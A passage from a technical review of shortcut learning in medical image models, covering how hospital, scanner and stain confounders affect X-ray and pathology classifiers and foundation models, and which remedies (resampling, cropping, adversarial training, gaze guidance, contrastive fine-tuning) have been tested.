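A network's design most clearly affects which cue it learns when two cues predict the training labels equally well. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used collages that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph. A network with the usual activation function (the nonlinear step after each layer) relied mostly on the digit, which is simpler. Other activation functions, fitted to data, steered it towards either the digit or the photograph, though they did not completely prevent shortcuts. Training therefore does not lead to the simplest cue with every design. The result may not carry over to the merged COVID-19 data, where the source of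 an image predicts the label better than the lungs can.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves a broader theorem that is less useful for comparing architectures. Under the theorem, if a task has a fully reliable feature, any model that is right on some cases but not all must have what the paper defines as a shortcut feature. This would apply to nearly every medical classifier, including one that misses pneumonia only because its images are too small.

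### Do larger networks rely more on confounders?

The best-known evidence that model size matters comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues' *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). One of their tasks was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where most blond people were women. They divided the images into four groups by hair colour and gender and recorded the error in the group where the model did worst.

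They also weighted the training images so that each group counted equally. With two hospitals and two diagnoses, this would make the weighted prevalence 50% at both hospitals. The second term of the equation would then be 0 for every image, so using the hospital's prevalence would not improve the best prediction.

The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. As the researchers widened the network, its average error fell but its worst-group error rose to more than 60%. In a second task, which paired water birds and land birds with misleading backgrounds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for small models and 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image.

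Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorisation. A large network can fit every training image, so weighting the training images no longer forces it to find a rule that works for all groups. It can use the confounder for most images and memorise the exceptions. In their simulation with 3,000 training examples, a model that uses the confounder has to memorise 300 exceptions, while one that uses the real feature has to memorise about 480, because that feature is noisier and points to the wrong label in about 16% of cases. Training tends to find the solution with less to memorise. When the groups were the same size, larger models no longer did worse.

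But under ordinary training, without the example weights, small networks did badly too. Worst-group error was above 50% at every network size for hair colour and about 44% for birds. DeGrave and colleagues trained their COVID-19 detectors this way and suggest that this may be why AlexNet's gap was no smaller. Their data were completely confounded, with no exceptions to weight or memorise, so their experiment could hardly have tested Sagawa's explanation.

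Memorisation is probably not the whole explanation. It depends on training tending to separate the classes by the widest possible margin, but Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts can still dominate when the training method limits that margin.

A fair test on X-rays would need hospitals that each have patients with and without pneumonia. Researchers could train one architecture at several widths, weighting each combination of hospital and diagnosis equally. If worst-group error rose with width, that would support Sagawa's hypothesis for medical images. If the error rose just as much when the hospitals had equal numbers of cases and controls, something other than the confounder would be responsible.

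Large networks also did well when Sagawa's team changed the data instead of the weights. The team randomly discarded images until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the celebrity photographs. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of the best small network trained on the full dataset.

### Networks designed for radiology

Zech and colleagues suggested that networks designed for radiology might rely less on confounders, because they could use full-size images and focus on the lungs. They cited promising early results from such networks, but didn't test whether those networks relied less on cues to the hospital.

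The argument about resolution fits the equation, because if full-size images show the disease more clearly, the first term grows and the hospital matters less to the final decision. Suppose a finding visible only at full resolution is 100 times as common with pneumonia as without it. For patients with this finding, the best predicted probability of pneumonia is 98% at Mount Sinai and 55% at the NIH, compared with 72% and 6% for the weaker finding. Both patients would then count as positive at a threshold of 50%. But the hospital still multiplies the odds by 43, so patients with unclear findings would benefit much less.

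Full resolution could also make the hospital easier to recognise, since it preserves fine noise, compression artefacts and small lettering. But networks could already identify the hospital almost perfectly at 224 × 224 pixels, so the extra detail may add little. Directing the network to the lungs seems less promising, because the lung region also identifies the hospital.

The Adelaide hip fracture detector is encouraging because it used detailed, cropped images and maintained its performance after matching, but its training data also differed.

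To isolate the effect of resolution, researchers could repeat the resampling experiment with small and full-size versions of the same X-rays. At each size, they would train one network on hospitals with equal pneumonia prevalence and another on hospitals with very different prevalences, then test both elsewhere. If Zech's hypothesis is right, the second network would trail the first by less at full size. If both networks improved by the same amount, the extra detail would have helped them detect pneumonia without reducing the harm from the confounder. The external test would need far more pneumonia cases than the 39 in the Indiana data.

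## Hospital and scanner information in large pretrained models

A network trained on labelled X-rays learns to recognise the hospital because the hospital helps to predict the label. Foundation models mostly learn without diagnostic labels. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which developers pretrain a large network on unlabelled images, for example by having it fill in hidden parts of each one, and others then adapt it to a particular diagnosis with a small labelled dataset. It was reasonable to hope that this would reduce the problem, because pretraining includes no diagnoses that the network could associate with a hospital, and because a large collection can include images from many hospitals and scanners.

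The most detailed tests are of pathology models, which analyse microscope images of tissue. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue with dyes and scan the slides. Their dyes, procedures and scanners differ, so the colour and sharpness of an image can reveal where the slide came from, much as contrast can for an X-ray.

### Ten models for tissue slides

To find out whether a model encodes the hospital, researchers freeze it and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to name the medical centre from each image's embedding $z$, often about 1,000 numbers. With logistic regression, the probability of centre $c$ is

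$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{e^{w_c\cdot z+b_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{w_{c'}\cdot z+b_{c'}}}$$

Training the probe adjusts only the weights $w_c$ and the constants $b_c$. If the probe can predict the centre for new images, the embedding must already have contained that information.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, probed ten public models with 2,000 small patches of tissue from five medical centres. The patches showed breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach cancers, though not every centre supplied every cancer. Logistic regression on the models' embeddings identified the correct centre for 93.2% to 99.3% of the patches, depending on the model. Always guessing the most common centre would have been correct for 25%. Phikon-v2's embeddings gave the highest accuracy for centre, but the same method identified the type of cancer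 from them for only 83% of the patches.

These accuracies may be a little too high. Each slide supplied ten patches, and if these were split between the training and test data, the probe could have succeeded by recognising the slide.

De Jong and colleagues also wanted to know whether the cancer or the centre had more influence on which images a model treats as similar. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. Their robustness index is the number of these neighbours that have the same cancer type, divided by the number from the same centre, with both counts added up over all patches:

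$$R=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

Suppose a patch of breast cancer from centre A has these five nearest neighbours:

| Neighbour | Cancer type | Centre | Same type? | Same centre? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breast | A | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Colon | A | No | Yes |
| 3 | Breast | B | Yes | No |
| 4 | Liver | A | No | Yes |
| 5 | Breast | A | Yes | Yes |

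Three neighbours have the same type and four come from the same centre, so this patch alone would give an index of 3/4, or 0.75.

Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. The lowest value that de Jong and colleagues mention is 0.74, for Phikon-v2. With the mix of patches in this dataset, a model that grouped them perfectly by cancer type and ignored the centre would score 4. It would not reach the infinite index that de Jong and colleagues describe as ideal, because some neighbours would come from the same centre by chance. A model that did the opposite would score 0.25, and random embeddings would score 1. Virchow2 is therefore much closer to 1, a tie between cancer type and centre, than to the best possible score of 4, and a probe could still identify the centre from its embeddings with 95.7% accuracy.

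### PathoROB and its revised index

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work into a public benchmark, PathoROB, with four datasets covering 28 biological classes, such as tissue and cancer types, from 34 medical centres. It tested 20 foundation models and found weaknesses in all of them. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, a probe could identify the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy.

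PathoROB uses a different robustness index. It leaves out other patches from the same slide, and it ignores neighbours that match a patch in both class and centre or in neither, because their similarity could have either cause. The index is the share of the remaining neighbours that match in class:

$$RI=\frac{\text{same class, other centre}}{\text{same class, other centre}+\text{other class, same centre}}$$

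In the example above, one neighbour (number 3) matches only in cancer type and two (numbers 2 and 4) match only in centre, so the index is 1/3, or 0.33.

The new index runs from 0 to 1, with a tie at 0.5. For the same set of neighbours, the old index is above 1 exactly when the new one is above 0.5. But neighbours that match in both class and centre pull the old index towards 1, which can hide a large imbalance. If 40 of 50 neighbours match in both, two match only in class and eight match only in centre, the old index is 42/48, or 0.88, and the new one is 2/10, or 0.20.

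According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), PathoROB's scores for the 20 models range from 0.463 to 0.877. These scores depend heavily on the dataset. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) applied the same index to 20 pathology models on Camelyon, a PathoROB dataset whose classes are tumour and normal tissue. The scores ranged from 0.009 to 0.842, and 11 of the 20 models scored below 0.5.

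Grisi and colleagues also point out a flaw in the index. On Camelyon, they used the 11 nearest neighbours of each patch, and for most patches, each of the 11 matched in both respects or in neither. Those patches did not contribute to the score, so it was based on only 10% to 46% of the patches, depending on the model, and different models were scored on different patches.

Their alternative gives every patch a score. It searches outwards until it has found the five nearest patches with the same class from another centre, at an average distance $d_{\text{class}}$, and the five nearest with another class from the same centre, at an average distance $d_{\text{centre}}$:

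$$\text{margin}=\frac{d_{\text{centre}}-d_{\text{class}}}{d_{\text{centre}}+d_{\text{class}}}$$

A positive margin means that tissue class influences similarity more than the centre does. Virchow2 had a median margin of 0.20 on Camelyon, so for a typical patch the misleading neighbours were 1.5 times as far away as the useful ones. But the margin was zero or negative for 13% of patches, and for 99% with Hibou-L, the lowest-ranked model. The margin ranked the models in nearly the same order as PathoROB's index, so the flaw matters more for judging individual images than for choosing between models.

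### Do larger training sets help?

Ebbert and Della Corte also report that Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.692 between the size of a model's training set and its robustness. According to HealthCapital's article, larger models trained on more diverse data did best, along with models trained on images and text together. This suggests that scale helps, but the models also differ in age, design and training method, and larger collections often include more laboratories, so the correlation isn't enough to identify which of these made the difference.

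Newer versions of a model, trained on more data, did not always do better in de Jong's test. Virchow2 has the same architecture as Virchow but trained on about twice as many slides (3.1 million), and its index was 1.2, compared with 0.93 for Virchow. Phikon-v2 trained on 460 million patches and did worse than the original Phikon, which trained on 40 million (0.74 against 0.84).

As a control, Grisi and colleagues tested DINOv2-B, a general model trained on ordinary photographs, on Camelyon. Its median margin was 0.05, higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models. It also separated tumour from normal tissue least accurately, at 92%, though the other models were not far ahead. Some models apparently learned more about both the laboratory and the disease from pretraining on tissue slides, which makes the benefit of medical pretraining look less certain.

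*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that large and diverse training data have not made foundation models robust to technical differences. More recent models may do better. *Atlas 2* (2026) is the most robust pathology model so far, according to its developers. They include the company Aignostics, whose researchers also helped create PathoROB, so an independent comparison would be useful.

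### Why a model learns the stain without labels

Recognising the laboratory can lower a network's training error even when it is pretrained without labels. In masked image modelling, the network is given part of an image and predicts the pixels in the hidden parts. Suppose half of the slides come from a laboratory whose stain gives an average brightness of 0.7, and half from one where the average is 0.5. A network that predicts the tissue perfectly but can't recognise the stain would do best to assume an average of 0.6, which adds 0.01 to its mean squared error. A network that can also infer the stain from the visible parts avoids this error.

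Contrastive learning also encourages a network to recognise which laboratory an image came from. The network sees two altered versions of each image, often different crops, and has to match them among all the images in a batch. If a batch contains 512 images from eight laboratories in equal numbers, a network that can recognise only the laboratory narrows the choice to 64. Its cross-entropy loss falls from ln 512 (6.2) to ln 64 (4.2). Randomly changing the colours of each version makes the stain less useful for matching, but traces of the scanner, such as sharpness, may remain.

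The model can then learn to associate a hospital with a diagnosis during adaptation, if the labelled dataset has more cancer cases from one hospital than from others. DeGrave and colleagues' logistic regression on features learned from photographs probably picked up confounders in this way.

Evidence from photographs suggests that labels make the problem worse, although they aren't necessary for it. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues studied barely visible traces of JPEG compression and camera settings. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings. They trained networks on versions of the dataset in which between 0% and 100% of the images had their class's setting and the rest had a random one.

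When the compression settings were entirely random, a probe could identify them barely better than chance. As the association between class and compression became stronger, the probe became more accurate, and the network got worse at classifying the original test photographs but better at classifying test photographs with the same association. This is direct evidence that the network used the compression to recognise objects.

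The networks trained on strongly associated data also became better at encoding other traces, such as camera make and resizing, although the experiment had not linked these to the classes. Stojnić and colleagues think the networks had learned to rely on fine pixel detail in general. If medical networks behave similarly, a hospital's image compression could also make them more sensitive to its scanners.

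Camera settings are also associated with what people photograph. In a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks to match images with captions on three subsets of 6.4 million images. They then tested each network on finding a photograph of the same subject taken with another type of camera. The type of camera used for the incorrect candidates affected the results more for networks trained on the subset with the strongest association between camera settings and subject.

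Models trained without labels or captions, such as DINOv2, were less sensitive to these traces but still affected, because the traces help to match two versions of an image. The lack of labels may not be the main reason for the lower sensitivity, since DINOv2's training also blurs images and changes their colours, and in the same study these alterations made a network trained with labels less sensitive too. Phikon-v2 used the DINOv2 method on tissue slides and still encoded almost perfectly which centre a slide came from, so the method doesn't reliably protect medical models.

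### When the hospital leads to a wrong prediction

High probe accuracies and low robustness indexes don't show that any patient would be misdiagnosed. De Jong and colleagues came closer to showing this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its most similar labelled patches. Its errors are easy to trace because researchers can see which neighbours had the wrong type.

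They did this for breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 it was above 95% among the closest neighbours. The centre wasn't a confounder here, because every centre supplied equal numbers of both cancers. It still contributed to errors by making the models' representations of different tissues from the same centre more similar.

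This result applies most directly to nearest-neighbour classifiers, since a logistic regression can give little weight to the numbers that encode the centre. De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression failed more often on the patches where the centre had misled the nearest-neighbour method. This is weaker evidence of the same problem, because patches with unclear tissue would be hard for both methods.

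PathoROB also tests what happens when the centre is a confounder. HealthCapital describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. One patch can't show how often this happens, but Grisi and colleagues ran PathoROB's test on 20 models. They trained simple classifiers on frozen embeddings and gradually increased the association between centre and tissue class in the training data until it was complete.

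On new images from the same centres, performance fell most for the models with the lowest margins. The rank correlation between a model's median margin and how well it kept its performance was 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. At centres not in the training data, it was 0.64 to 0.85, probably because unfamiliar images also cause other errors. The index can therefore indicate which models will lose the most performance when trained on a badly confounded dataset.

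Whether a probe can identify the centre is less informative. Grisi and colleagues also tested four models that embed whole slides, using prostate biopsies from two centres. A probe could identify the centre almost perfectly from all four models' embeddings. But as the association between centre and disease increased, the average loss of above-chance performance on images from those centres ranged from 6.5% for one model to 24.5% for another. How strongly an embedding encodes the disease may matter as much as whether it encodes the centre.

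Ebbert and Della Corte's own small experiment supports this. They used nine prostate slides from nine patients to test whether seven models could grade cancer on a slide the classifier had not seen. HistoEncoder, pretrained on prostate tissue, encoded slide identity most strongly, with a probe accuracy of 90.3%. It was also the best at grading unseen slides, with an accuracy of 59.7%. For Virchow2, the figures were 81.0% and 47.2%. All nine slides came from one hospital, so the test concerns differences between slides and patients, not between hospitals.

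*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours, with controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different stains. Other researchers have used PathoROB to test whether further training makes models more robust. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tested ten models this way.

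### Chest X-ray models

Chest X-ray embeddings also reflect where an image came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models on X-rays from six datasets. On average, two models shared less than one of an X-ray's ten nearest neighbours. Their agreement depended more on the source dataset and the projection than on the findings in the images.

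In the study, two radiologists also judged which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third. No model's choices matched theirs significantly more often than chance. A system that retrieves similar cases for a doctor could therefore return X-rays that are alike for reasons unrelated to the disease.

This may matter less for classifiers. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used unlabelled X-rays to fit a linear mapping from one model's embeddings to another's. Classifiers for 14 chest findings then worked on the second model with no average loss in AUC. The models evidently contained much of the same information about disease, although they differed in which X-rays they represented as similar. But the classifiers may also have relied on some of the same confounders, which the preserved AUC wouldn't reveal.

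### Models that combine X-rays with text

A vision-language model takes an image and written text, such as a question or the patient's history, and usually answers in words. The text can give the model clues that don't come from the lungs. A preliminary note, for example, can reflect a doctor's suspicion, as an urgent order did in the hip fracture study. The image can also contain text, and some vision transformers have attention heads that respond to lettering in the corner.

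*MC-CXR* (2026) measured how misleading context affects ten of these models. It took cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from the X-ray alone and added a preliminary note suggesting a different answer. On average, the models changed 78.1% of their correct answers, and 85.3% of the new answers matched the note. Because the X-ray stayed the same, the diagnosis must have depended on the note.

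Misleading images had a less specific effect. Overlays that didn't point to the finding changed 61.7% of answers, but only 16.5% of the new answers matched the one the overlay suggested. The overlays may have confused the models by making the images unfamiliar, rather than serving as evidence for an answer. Adding an earlier X-ray from a different patient changed 35.7% of answers. All ten models followed misleading text more often than misleading images.

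Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found the same preference for text in tests on MIMIC-CXR. Irrelevant reports strongly influenced the answers, and small changes to the wording of a question could reverse a correct diagnosis. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) adds a control, a language model that gets the question but no X-ray. This model can succeed only by using the wording or what it learned in training about how common each finding is, and a model that gets the X-ray could succeed in the same way.

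These experiments show that vision-language models can use text as a shortcut, but they give little evidence about hospital markers or scanners. A more direct test would repeat DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap on many X-rays while keeping the question and the patient's history the same.

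## Changes to data and training tested as remedies

Researchers have tried to prevent shortcuts by changing the training images, hiding parts of them or penalising a network for using a confounder. The useful test of such a remedy is to compare models trained with and without it on sources that supplied no training images, but few studies have done this. A higher AUC at the training hospitals doesn't show that the remedy worked, because recognising the hospital also raises that AUC.

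### Collecting and resampling data

The simplest remedy is for every hospital to supply images of patients with and without the disease, taken in the same period and on the same machines. If the prevalence is also equal, recognising the hospital gives a network no advantage. When Zech and colleagues balanced the prevalence in their two hospital systems, the gap between internal and external performance nearly disappeared. Zhang and colleagues' results with COVID-19 detectors also support this approach. The detector trained on Henry Ford's patients did much better on new sources than the one trained on the merged COVIDx collection, although the training sets also differed in other ways.

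The Spanish pairing showed that collecting both classes in the same region is not enough if they still come from different archives. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training images the same way the model's future users will. They also suggest replacing the yes-or-no label with a score for how much evidence of COVID-19 the X-ray shows. They didn't test this, but it should help because patients from an all-positive archive would have different scores, which a network that recognised only the archive couldn't predict.

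If the images already exist, researchers can equalise prevalence between hospitals by discarding some of them, but this can remove most of the positive images. Zech and colleagues' data included about 14,500 positive images from Mount Sinai. To lower that hospital's prevalence to the NIH's 1.2% while keeping all its negative images, the team could have kept only about 340 of the positive ones.

The alternative is to keep every image and weight its loss. For an image with label $y$ from source $s$, the weight is

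$$w=\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid s)}$$

which makes the weighted prevalence the same at every source. About 10.3% of the pooled images were positive, so each positive NIH image would get a weight of 0.103/0.012, or about 8.5, and each positive Mount Sinai image a weight of 0.3. A few wrong labels at the NIH would then have a large effect. Large networks can also memorise the heavily weighted images, and in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment with photographs, discarding images worked better for them.

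It isn't clear that discarding images to balance the training data would help at a new hospital. On the Indiana images, Zech and colleagues' network trained on balanced data had a lower AUC than the one trained on all the images, which still contained the confounder, but that network also had far more data. A fair comparison would train networks on the same confounded collection, with and without resampling, and test both at another hospital.

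Neither method works when confounding is complete, because the source of the positive images has no negative images to keep or weight. Synthetic images could fill in the missing groups, but training on X-rays generated by RoentMod only slightly improved pneumonia detection on PadChest.

### Cropping the image to the lungs

One possible remedy is to crop the image, which removes the laterality marker and most printed text. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, tested this on 2,678 X-rays from eight sources. They trained one network to outline the lungs, blacked out everything else and cropped the image to what remained. They then trained three convolutional networks to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, once with full images and once with only the lungs.

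The best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 on full images to 0.83 on images masked to show only the lungs, and the score for other pneumonia fell from 0.91 to 0.89. Teixeira and colleagues suspect that the full-image models relied on annotations such as "AP Portable", which would be common among very ill patients. Saliency maps combined across the whole test set support this, because those for the full-image models often highlighted the upper corners, where such text usually is. But the mask also hides the heart and the edges of the chest, so some of the drop could come from losing real signs of illness.

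When networks were trained to name the source of each image, their average F1 score for the two main sources fell from 0.93 on full images to 0.78 on the lungs alone. GitHub-COVID supplied most of the COVID-19 images, and a collection from a pneumonia contest run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) supplied most of the normal ones. Networks still recognised the RSNA images with an F1 score of 0.91, so a COVID-19 detector could learn to call those images negative.

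Teixeira and colleagues also tested their detectors on COVID-19 images from different archives than those used for training. The detectors reached an AUC of 0.90, and the team concludes that they were identifying COVID-19 and not the source. However, RSNA images were in both the training and the test data, as the team acknowledges, so a network that recognised them could do well without detecting disease. The team also ran this test only on segmented images, so it can't show whether segmentation improved performance on new sources.

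Ben Ahmed and colleagues' detectors did poorly on new sources even with images cropped to the lungs, but the team had no uncropped version for comparison.

Cropping preserves contrast and sharpness because it removes pixels without changing the values of those that remain. Resizing the crops can even add a cue. Teixeira and colleagues cropped images that were 400 pixels wide and resized each crop to a width of 300 pixels. If the lungs were 200 pixels wide in one image and 300 in another, the first crop would be enlarged 1.5 times and become blurrier, while the second would stay the same. The blur would then indicate how much of the frame the lungs had filled, which depends on the patient's position and distance from the X-ray tube.

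Histogram equalization changes pixel values, and it greatly improved the performance of Shin and colleagues' model on images from a new source. Because the model had been trained on images from a single X-ray system, the result shows that equalization can correct unfamiliar grey levels, but it doesn't show that equalization prevents shortcuts.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to remove information about a confounder from the embedding. One network, the encoder, turns the X-ray into an embedding, from which a classifier predicts the disease. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the confounder from the same embedding. The adversary learns to lower its own loss, while the encoder learns to raise the adversary's loss and lower the classifier's:

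$$L_{\text{encoder}}=L_{\text{disease}}-\lambda L_{\text{confounder}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises information about the confounder. Suppose half of the images are AP (front-to-back) and half are PA (back-to-front). One possible embedding reveals the projection almost perfectly and has a disease loss of 0.39 and an adversary loss of 0.01. Another hides the projection and has a disease loss of 0.45 and an adversary loss of 0.69, which is no better than chance. Ordinary training would select the first because its disease loss is lower. With $\lambda=1$, the encoder's loss is 0.39 − 0.01 = 0.38 for the first and 0.45 − 0.69 = −0.24 for the second, so adversarial training would select the second.

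Janizek and colleagues used this method in 2020 to train a pneumonia detector to be insensitive to an X-ray's projection (AP or PA). They reported that it performed better on images from an outside hospital than a detector trained in the ordinary way. Projection suits this method because hospitals take both AP and PA images of patients with and without pneumonia. The method needs a record of the confounder for each training image, which is one reason DeGrave and colleagues want dataset publishers to include more details of how hospitals took and processed the images.

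Training a network against an adversary that predicts an X-ray's projection leaves other cues in place. When Hill's group at Dartmouth stopped a network from learning one confounder in knee X-rays, the network learned another. Training the adversary to predict the image's source instead would cover markers, scanners and processing together, but this fails when confounding is complete, meaning that each source supplies images of only one class.

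In that case, the source and the diagnosis are the same label. Anything in the embedding that helps the classifier helps the adversary equally, so if both are as good as possible, their losses are equal. The encoder's loss becomes

$$L_{\text{encoder}}=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{disease}}$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the optimal encoder minimizes the disease loss and learns the same shortcut as before. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it maximizes the disease loss, and the embedding loses all information about the diagnosis. No value of $\lambda$ separates the disease from the source. DeGrave and colleagues therefore rule out, for datasets like theirs, the popular methods for making a model insensitive to the source of its images.

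Partial confounding causes a milder version of the problem. In Zech and colleagues' pooled data, about 92% of the positive images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the negative ones. Even the output of a perfect pneumonia detector that used no scanner information would help the adversary predict the hospital, so the penalty would discourage accurate detection. Training one adversary on positive images and another on negative ones avoids this, because pneumonia status is the same throughout each group and can't help predict the hospital. This doesn't work with complete confounding, because all the images in each group would come from a single source.

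### Fine-tuning at the new hospital

A developer can train a model a little further on images from the place where doctors will use it, rather than trying to make it work everywhere. Ben Ahmed and colleagues tried this with their worst detector, which they had trained on COVID-19 images from Hannover and pneumonia images from the NIH. They trained it further on 80 COVID-19 images from BIMCV-COVID-19+ in Spain and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert in California, and its accuracy on those two sources improved.

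The team suggests that fine-tuning helped the network ignore confounders and learn more meaningful features. But the new positives and negatives again came from different archives, so the network could have replaced one shortcut with another, recognizing images from Valencia instead of images from Hannover. The network had also trained on these archives, so they were no longer new sources. A test on a third pair of archives would better show whether it had learned signs of disease.

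Part of the improvement might come from adjusting to the brightness and contrast of the new images, rather than from learning about the disease or a new shortcut. Ben Ahmed and colleagues' method keeps most of the network fixed but updates its batch normalization, which rescales each feature by its average and spread across the training images. This update partly corrects for such differences between images. The team acknowledges it still has to show that the model learned medically relevant features.

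Local fine-tuning makes more sense when one hospital supplies both classes. If the model then becomes more accurate on new patients there, the hospital benefits, even if nobody knows which cues the model uses. But the model could be relying on portable machines or chest drains, and its accuracy could fall when the hospital replaces a scanner.

### Guiding attention with a radiologist's gaze

Radiologists' eye movements can also guide which parts of an image a network uses. In *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022) recorded these movements and made a heat map of where the radiologists' gaze rested. They divided each image into 196 patches and kept only the 49 that the radiologists had looked at most. A vision transformer (ViT) processed these patches, and a direct connection added the full set back before the last layer to preserve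 the wider context.

The gaze-guided network had 22 million weights, as many as the plain ViT used for comparison. On 83 test images from a mammography dataset, its accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 83.1% for the plain ViT, and its AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.85. A control with the same design used a network's own saliency map instead of a radiologist's gaze to choose the patches. Its accuracy was 83.1%, the same as the plain ViT's, and its AUC was 0.90. The radiologist's gaze therefore seems to account for the gain in accuracy and about half of the gain in AUC.

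However, a plain ResNet-50, a convolutional network that used no gaze data, classified 91.6% of the same images correctly, one image fewer than the gaze-guided ViT, and had a slightly higher AUC. Gaze may mainly have compensated for the difficulty of training a ViT on a few hundred images. Accuracy also depended on how the model used the gaze, falling to 79.5% when Ma and colleagues kept one square block of 49 patches around the point of greatest attention.

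Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image*, compared more designs, so their results help separate supervision from architecture. Their own model is a graph network, which links patches with similar content. It adds a component that learns to predict a radiologist's gaze from the image, and then favours links between the patches the radiologist would look at. Doctors therefore don't need an eye tracker to use it. These are the AUCs for pneumothorax on the SIIM-ACR dataset and for pneumonia, heart failure or normal lungs on a small set of MIMIC-CXR images:

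| Network | SIIM-ACR, no gaze | SIIM-ACR, gaze | MIMIC-CXR, no gaze | MIMIC-CXR, gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.824 | 0.713 | 0.850 | 0.861 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.858 | 0.703 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.861 | 0.727 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| Vision transformer | 0.842 | 0.753 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| Graph network | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.857 | 0.886 |

The effect of gaze varied by network and dataset. On SIIM-ACR, the AUC fell by about 0.09 to 0.16 for four of the five networks and rose only for Wu and colleagues' graph network. On the MIMIC-CXR images, gaze made little difference to the AUC of the same four, but their accuracy rose by about five to seven percentage points. The graph network improved on both datasets, but its gaze version also had the extra component. A control that trained this component on something other than gaze, such as lung outlines, would show how much the gaze itself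 contributed.

Both teams split their datasets at random and did not test at other hospitals, so they can't show that gaze guidance reduces reliance on hospital cues. Ma and colleagues compared saliency maps for 410 mammograms and judged that gaze had improved 264 of them, but a map that highlights the right tissue doesn't show which feature the network used. The crops may also have contained a shortcut, because the team centred test crops on the mass if there was one and cropped normal breasts at random. The amount of background could therefore have differed between the classes.

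Gaze guidance has the same limit as cropping, because contrast and sharpness remain in the patches a radiologist looks at. It may also preserve some shortcuts. A radiologist looking for a pneumothorax will probably notice a chest drain, and the gaze map would then direct the network to it.

Lung outlines can also guide training, and they are easier to obtain than gaze data. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, gave the network the whole X-ray but penalised it if more than half of its saliency map was outside the lungs. A second penalty discouraged it from depending much more on one of texture, shape or brightness than on the others. The method measured this dependence by blurring the lungs, shuffling pieces of them or halving their brightness, and recording how much each change altered the output.

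The F1 score of a DenseNet-121 rose from 0.899 to 0.931, and eight other networks gained 0.02 to 0.03. The similar gains suggest that the benefit didn't depend on one architecture. The penalty on the saliency map may not have caused them, because in the DenseNet trained without it, an average of 90% of the map was already inside the lungs, so the penalty would seldom have applied. The study didn't test the two penalties separately.

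Batchuluun and colleagues also trained and tested only on the COVID-19 Radiography Database, which merges several sources, and they acknowledge the need for other datasets. They apparently enlarged the smaller classes with altered copies before splitting the data into training and test sets. The 1,345 images of viral pneumonia became 5,000, so with a random split, most test images in that class would have had another version of the same X-ray in the training set. This could have inflated the scores both with and without the penalties.

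### Making pathology models less sensitive to the laboratory

Foundation models for tissue slides have provided the largest improvements on a measure of hospital influence. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that uses a dataset designed for this purpose. The dataset's creators cut thin neighbouring slices from samples of 46 human tissue types, stained them by 13 procedures and scanned each on seven machines. They aligned the 91 resulting slide images so that a patch at any of 16,278 locations shows nearly the same tissue in all of them.

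At each training step, SPECTRA picks two combinations of stain and scanner, $a$ and $b$, and 900 locations. For a patch at location $i$ in $a$, the model has to find the matching patch among the 900 in $b$. Leaving out some extra weights, the loss for that patch is

$$L_i=-\ln\frac{e^{z_{a,i}\cdot z_{b,i}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{900}e^{z_{a,i}\cdot z_{b,j}/\tau}}$$

The embedding $z$ is scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is fixed at 0.07. In ordinary contrastive pretraining, recognising the laboratory lowers the loss because it narrows down the candidates. Here, all 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so a model that recognised only those would do no better than chance, with a loss of ln 900, or 6.8. The lowest loss comes from embeddings that depend on the tissue and change little between scanners.

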